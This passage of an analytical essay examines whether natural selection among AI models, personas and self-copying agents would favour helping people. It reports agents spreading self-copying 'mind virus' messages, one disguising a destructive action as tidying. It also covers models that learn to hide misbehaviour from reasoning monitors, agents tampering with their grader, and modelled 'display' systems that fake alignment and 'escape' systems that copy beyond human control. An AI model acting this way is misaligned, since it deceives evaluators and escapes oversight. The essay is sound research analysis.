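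Messages often changed in content as they spread. One about the dominance of American technology became a remark about the kind of computer the agents ran on. This was a transmission effect, since each agent reworded the message and tended to make it more acceptable. The breeding process produced messages with instructions to copy the text word for word, so high fidelity was itself a product of selection. These messages kept their original content for ten meetings.

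Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones because models often refused them. In the earlier model's terms, harm reduced the infection of strangers, so selection worked against it even though transmission was entirely horizontal. For example, if a harmful version infects 40% of the agents it meets and a mild one infects 50%, an initially equal mixture will be only about 10% harmful after ten rounds. This protection works only when the receiving model recognises the harm. Some of the bred messages that spread presented a destructive action as routine tidying.

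Adding a one-paragraph warning about mind viruses to an agent's instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The researchers bred more than 150 messages specifically to overcome the warning, and none spread past the first new agent. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the message. In this case, deliberate design easily beat selection, even though nobody had tried to optimise the warning.

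The experiments also help to explain why spiral personas looked so alike. Successful messages were full of talk about consciousness, persistence and networks of "nodes". This style seems to help messages spread a little, but it comes mostly from what language models associate with the task rather than from selection. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked a language model for new messages without breeding them, 96% contained the theme of consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the bred messages. Science-fiction language about nodes appeared in 86% of the new messages and 79% of the bred ones.

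Outside the laboratory there is even less sign of selection. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts, up to March 2026, from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and identified about 2,000 attempts by about 400 authors to spread something like a mind virus. One was an invitation to post in a certain forum and to repeat the invitation in all later posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably under one person's control, produced most of the activity. Some other agents complied, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven did. A mock religion lasted slightly longer, possibly because people had taken an interest in it.

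### Thresholds for evolvability

The assessment of evolvability that Rana and Singh propose would look for five properties:

- Agents can create new instances without a person's help.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, engagement, sales or success at evading controls affect which variants last.
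- The system can reach outside resources, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, merged models and other parts. They would allow release only under certain conditions, such as that the agent can't obtain cloud computing by itself and that developers can revoke every variant. Records of descent would also help researchers, because measuring selection among personas or agents requires knowing which came from which.

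Rana and Singh illustrate the urgency with an agent that rewrites its own prompt, memory and skills during one continuous run. The agent changes rapidly, but within a single lineage, so the selection term is zero.

A system either has each of the five properties or doesn't, so they are a poor measure of how strong selection would be. The agents on Moltbook had at least four of them, yet almost nothing spread beyond one step. A numerical threshold could use the average number of successors each copy leaves. In the chain experiment, a message infected about half the agents its carrier met. At that rate, if a company's agents each met 1.5 others before the company reset their files, each copy would leave an average of 0.75 successors, and the message would die out. If they each met three others, the average would be 1.5, and the message would spread until the company warned the agents or reset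 their files more often.

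## Whether an AI system's spread depends on its users doing well

Selection among open models, personas and self-copying agents looks weak so far, but it could become stronger. Strong selection would make AI systems good for people only if systems left more copies because they helped people. A mitochondrion meets this condition because it can't reach the next generation unless its host has children. An AI system would need either to depend on its users in a similar way to spread, or to have people who reward it for helping.

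### AI that children inherit

The scheme Rainey sketched in 2023 comes closest to the mitochondrion's route. Personal AI devices already differ from one another, because each adapts to its owner, but they don't reproduce. A law requiring parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's would add reproduction. Pairs of person and device would then meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection could act on them. This already happens to some extent when a child gets a parent's old phone.

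Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold, and illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put a red strain and a green strain in each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 of the mixed communities and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but both strains survived when they picked the communities closest to an even mix. Selection on whole communities had overcome the green strain's advantage inside each one. Rainey expects partners under such a regime to evolve ways of staying together, until they no longer need the scaffold. But people chose which communities reproduced, so the experiment shows what breeder selection can do.

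Selection would also favor inherited devices whose owners had the most surviving children, which is a narrower criterion than their owners' welfare. A device could spread by encouraging large families, but would gain almost nothing by making its owner's old age happier.

The process would also be very slow. A variant with a 10% advantage needs about 48 generations to rise from 1% to half of the population, which would take about 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. A company that replaced its model every four months would release 3,600 models in that time. Parents could hand down memories and settings, but each new model might use them differently. Rainey worries that states, or political and religious groups, would alter what parents pass on. That would be guided change, and it could benefit those groups but harm the family.

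In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg considered AI that people don't inherit at all. Passages that Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* describe a global system that doesn't replicate but persists because it integrates and coordinates people well. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary of their article by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes people as providing reproduction and energy while AI acts as the centre for information.

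Rainey wrote the following year that a system of this kind could change how humans evolve without making humans and AI a single evolutionary individual. The combination would count as an individual only if it reproduced as a unit and its offspring resembled it. Inherited devices would meet this condition. AI lineages that reproduced by themselves and became closely tied to people might also meet it, although their interests could diverge from ours. Keeping them aligned would require policing, sanctions or partner choice.

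Rainey thinks businesses could take this path. A firm might store its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system. Someone could then copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and run a similar firm. Competition could favour the combinations that founded the most successful descendants. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, and a firm could flourish this way even if its workers did not.

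Even a complete merger with AI wouldn't guarantee humans a good position. When two microbes merged to form the first complex cells, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried, and points out that in many such transitions the parts lost autonomy but formed a more stable organisation. Greater stability in the whole, however, gives little assurance that humans would do well as part of it.

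### One model for millions of users

Developers currently decide how many copies of an AI system to run and when to replace it, and neither decision depends on whether a user dies or has a child. V, defined in the earlier model as the share of copies that pass through the host's own offspring, is therefore close to zero.

A low V would favour harm only if harming users helped a system reach new ones. Unlike the hosts in that model, users can also respond to how a system treats them, by paying for it, recommending it or leaving. One satisfied subscriber among ten million hardly affects a model's future, but a change that led 5% more subscribers to renew would affect it a great deal.

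On this route, a system's spread depends on whether people keep using and paying for it, which can differ from whether they do well. A companion chatbot that helps a lonely user make friends may lose that user as a subscriber. At work, an employer often chooses the system and an employee has to use it, so the system can spread by pleasing the employer alone.

### Dependence without reward

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on us as we depend on animals. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people depend on cattle and still slaughter them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test Butler's idea with a model in which AI behaviour affects the growth of the human population and people's responses affect how AI systems reproduce.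 They conclude that depending on people is not enough to make AI systems treat people kindly.

Suppose two AI lineages both depend on people for computing power. One uses 10% of its resources to make people better off, and the other uses everything to make more copies. The help makes people richer, so they buy 20% more of both. The helpful lineage multiplies by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per generation and the other by 1.2. Both grow faster than they would if nobody helped, but the helpful lineage falls from half of the total to 26% after ten generations and 0.5% after 50.

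Selection depends on differences between lineages, so an AI system that helps people gains no advantage from a benefit that reaches every lineage equally. For selection to favor helping, people must give resources to the particular AI systems that helped them or copy those systems again.

Models that treat AI as a single population can miss the effects of selection among AI lineages. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) points out that AI systems depend on humans for training data, and predicts that more reciprocity between the two will make coexistence possible under a wider range of conditions. Even if that is true of humans and AI as a whole, selection could still remove the AI lineages that help humans.

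### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao's main result is that targeting can make help worthwhile even when it slows a lineage's ordinary growth. The individual in their model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes about three months to a year.

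An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more copies. These labels describe behaviour and imply nothing about motives. The trait that a lineage passes on is f, the share of its instances that are aligned.

Each generation has a probability p of a shock that affects every instance at once, such as a failure of shared infrastructure or an energy shortage. People then restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. Restoration by people gives an instance R copies. A lineage can also restore itself, which gives it A copies per instance. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m copies.

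| | Average copies after a shock | Average copies in a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | sR + A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)R + A | m |

Take a shock once in 50 generations on average (p = 0.02), a 10% cost of helping (c = 0.10), perfect targeting and no self-restoration. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times, but nobody restores it and the first shock wipes it out. A lineage that always helps gives up 10% of its growth in every normal generation. The lineage that does best in the long run is 20% aligned, so it gives up only 2% in normal times and people restore a fifth of it after a shock. In general, the best share is

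f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/R)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts for the restoration that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to restore itself. The formula requires s to be above one half. At one half, people restore both kinds equally often and selection favours no alignment at all.

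Two thresholds follow. Selection favours some alignment only if targeting is accurate enough:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/R) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

For a given accuracy, the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's, must also be low enough:

A/R < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, a lineage that can't restore itself needs s to be above about 0.855. Lo and Zhao find that, under perfect targeting, all alignment disappears once A/R reaches about 0.20, so selection no longer favors helping people once a lineage has even a fifth of their capacity to restore it. The table gives the best aligned share for several combinations.

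| Targeting accuracy (s) | A/R = 0 | A/R = 0.1 | A/R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regular rewards can work much better than rescue after rare disasters. Suppose that in normal generations people also give the instances they favour extra resources worth a fraction B of an instance's usual output, with the same accuracy. Selection favours full alignment if

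(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative evolves if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Here, targeting accuracy takes the place of relatedness. If helping costs 10% and s is only 0.8, a reward of about 17% is enough. Restoration alone would produce no alignment at that accuracy.

One of the weaknesses of the insurance mechanism as an account of real AI is that it assumes instances of a lineage act independently, so that some can help while others don't. But copies of one model run the same weights and often behave alike. If all of them acted the same way, selection would favour either full alignment or none. With the same p and c, perfect targeting and no regular rewards, full alignment would then win only if A/R were below about 0.006.

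People would also find it hard to restore one instance and not another. A company that recovers from a failure normally brings back the whole model, including any behaviour that doesn't help users. People could then be selective only by choosing which models to bring back.

The mechanism is also slow. With s at 0.95 and no self-restoration, the best lineage grows about 1.1% faster per generation than one that never helps. If it started at 1% of the population and the rest never helped, it would take about 400 generations on average to reach half, or 200 years at two generations a year. Developers could train a model to help people, or just as easily to stop helping, long before such selection had much effect. Lo and Zhao also have no record of suitable failures from which to estimate p.

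### How the incentive can disappear

AI systems could come to depend less on people to restore them. Suppose a lineage can use resources either to help people or to build its own backups and repair systems. With c at 0.10, s at 0.95 and R at 1, helping brings 0.9 more copies after a shock than not helping, or nine per unit of resources used. If self-repair brings more than nine per unit, selection favours lineages that do only that, and alignment falls abruptly to zero rather than declining gradually.

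Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any improvement in technology. If people can restore only a fixed total, each instance's share shrinks as instances multiply. Under perfect targeting, with the usual p and c, a lineage whose A/R starts at 0.05 should be about 15% aligned, and its alignment falls to zero once the AI population has grown a little more than fourfold. The loss becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks keep cutting the population back, and alignment can return. This dilution is more likely when help requires scarce hardware or skilled labour, because a software repair that works for every copy doesn't run out.

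People might also stop targeting. Working out which AI systems really help takes effort, but even people who make no effort can enjoy the result, which makes it what economists call a public good. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, one that makes the effort to target and one that restores AI systems indiscriminately. If both kinds benefit equally from aligned AI, those who target have fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and alignment is then lost.

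Targeting can last if those who target keep some of the benefit, but only with enough participants. In the numerical case above, with no self-restoration, about 71% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any alignment. Below that level, a person who starts targeting takes on a burden and changes nothing. Each additional participant above it makes AI more helpful, which makes targeting more worthwhile for the others.

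Humans evolve far too slowly for genetic change to matter here, but the problem remains even though people can give up an unrewarding habit within weeks. Suppose comparing chatbots carefully takes $20 worth of a customer's time and improves the market by $1,000, spread evenly over a million users. The comparison is well worth making for society, but the customer who makes it gains only a tenth of a cent. A regulator or testing organisation could do the work once for everybody, which would avoid the problem as long as someone paid for it and buyers acted on the results.

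Partial alignment may also be too little for humans to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned AI activity increases the human population, self-directed activity reduces it, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally powerful and can increase without limit, at least half of AI activity must be aligned for humans to survive alongside an AI population that can grow without them. In the numerical case, the best lineage is at most 20% aligned.

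Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 parameter combinations with no self-restoration, using ranges they chose for illustration. The aligned share was high enough in only 2.4% of them, or 36.4% when people also gave regular rewards worth 20% of an instance's output. They warn against treating these figures as probabilities.

In the model, AI that depends entirely on people to restore it can't drive them to extinction, even if it does too little to help them. If people begin to die out, they can restore fewer AI instances, so the AI population shrinks and does less damage. This protection doesn't apply to an AI population that can recover and grow by itself.

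### Penalties and apparent compliance

People can also penalise AI systems that don't help, by refusing to deploy them or cutting their computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under these penalties. Self-directed systems accept the risk of a penalty. Compliant systems really help, at cost c. Display systems spend resources to look aligned while remaining self-directed, and escape systems spend resources to copy themselves through channels people don't control.

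Evaluators misjudge a fraction ε of self-directed and compliant systems, and a system they judge self-directed loses a fraction π of its copies. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth as a percentage of the growth of a system with none of these losses.

| Type of system | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
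|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% | 73% | 19% |
| Compliant | 89.1% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fastest-growing | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A very strong penalty backfires because it also penalizes compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, while display systems always pass. If evaluators' error rate fell from 10% to 5%, compliant systems would grow fastest at every penalty above about 0.11, including the maximum. However, if looking aligned were less of a burden than being aligned, no penalty would make compliant systems grow fastest.

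Lo and Zhao cite evidence that AI systems respond to imperfect evaluation in this way. In one experiment, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The first behaviour was learned in training and the second occurred during a single test, and neither involved competing lineages. The results therefore support the warning about penalties but don't show natural selection.

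Alignment that people establish through penalties may not survive once the penalties end. If helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per generation and nobody targets rewards, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its initial value over 50 generations. The change can be much slower if self-directed lineages are initially rare and people still target restoration. In three such simulated cases, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to its long-run aligned share. A system tested soon after people lift controls could therefore look much safer than its distant descendants.

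### Shared fate without selection

If harming customers would lose a company business, the company can foresee this and retrain its model before anyone leaves. This can happen with a single model, without selection among competing variants, so the shared-fate argument might hold for AI even if the evolutionary version fails.

Suppose a chatbot subscriber pays $20 a month and stays for 24 months, bringing in $480. A feature that encourages long sessions would add $3 a month. If users found that it harmed them and left after 18 months, each would bring in $414, so a developer who foresaw this wouldn't add it. If they became dependent and stayed the full 24 months, each would bring in $552, so adding the feature would be profitable.

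Liability could reverse that decision. If one user in 10,000 suffered a serious injury and won $1 million, the expected cost would be $100 per user, and revenue after damages would fall to $452. If only half of the injured users won their cases, revenue after damages would be $502, and the feature would be profitable again. Courts face the same problem as people who try to target their rewards, because they have to connect a particular harm to a particular system.

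Customers' freedom to leave doesn't protect people who are harmed by an AI system they don't use. It also pressures developers to provide what customers want, which may not be good for those customers. For example, the users whose protests brought back GPT-4o wanted a warm chatbot that some of them were already very attached to.

Over the longer term, the mutual need between humans and AI could disappear. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that people keep their bargaining power as long as AI complements their work and they remain indispensable. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks how long being indispensable could protect people from an AI population that doesn't care about them.

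In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI also makes the resources in human hands more productive, so people need only a fraction x of the stock to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources four times as productive, x is a quarter. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce with all the resources but no human contribution. Provided that sustaining human labour and institutions takes no more than x, a division that leaves both sides better off exists only if

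θ < 1 − x

If θ is 0.5, AI gains from any deal that gives people less than half of the resources, so both sides gain when people get between a quarter and a half. If θ is 0.8, AI gains only when people get less than a fifth, which leaves them worse off than before AI. The condition doesn't depend directly on how capable AI is, but Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need people less.

People could still have leverage if they could impose large losses on AI, though those losses would matter less as AI's output grew. Without leverage, people would remain as well off as before only if AI cared enough about them. They might accept a bad deal peacefully because refusing would be worse.

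Mohseni's argument treats AI as a party with its own goals. Mohseni notes that as long as AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, so the same reasoning applies to a company that no longer needs a particular group of people as workers or customers. Selection enters the argument only later, with the claim that if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while people reliably sanction the misaligned ones, for example when developers retire them or customers leave.

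Several of Lo and Zhao's conclusions therefore hold as ordinary economics, even if no AI variant leaves more copies than another. A developer has little reason to pay for benefits that its rivals share equally. Customers have little reason to investigate AI systems on everyone's behalf. A developer that faces heavy penalties and weak tests may train its model to pass the tests.

The insurance result is harder to apply to a company's choices. With perfect targeting, the usual p and c, and R and m both equal to 1, an aligned instance gains an average of 0.02 copies per generation from restoration after shocks and loses 0.098 by helping. A company that cared only about average returns would therefore choose no alignment. Selection favours some alignment because a lineage that dies out in a shock can't recover, however fast it grew before. A company could reach a similar result if it were cautious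 enough to insure itself against ruin.

Rainey's joint individual also depends on selection, as does any prediction based purely on the route of transmission. A company that hopes to keep a family as customers for decades may have an economic reason to treat them well. That reason comes from the payments the company expects, so it would be just as strong if each generation of the family received a newly trained model that inherited nothing from the previous one.
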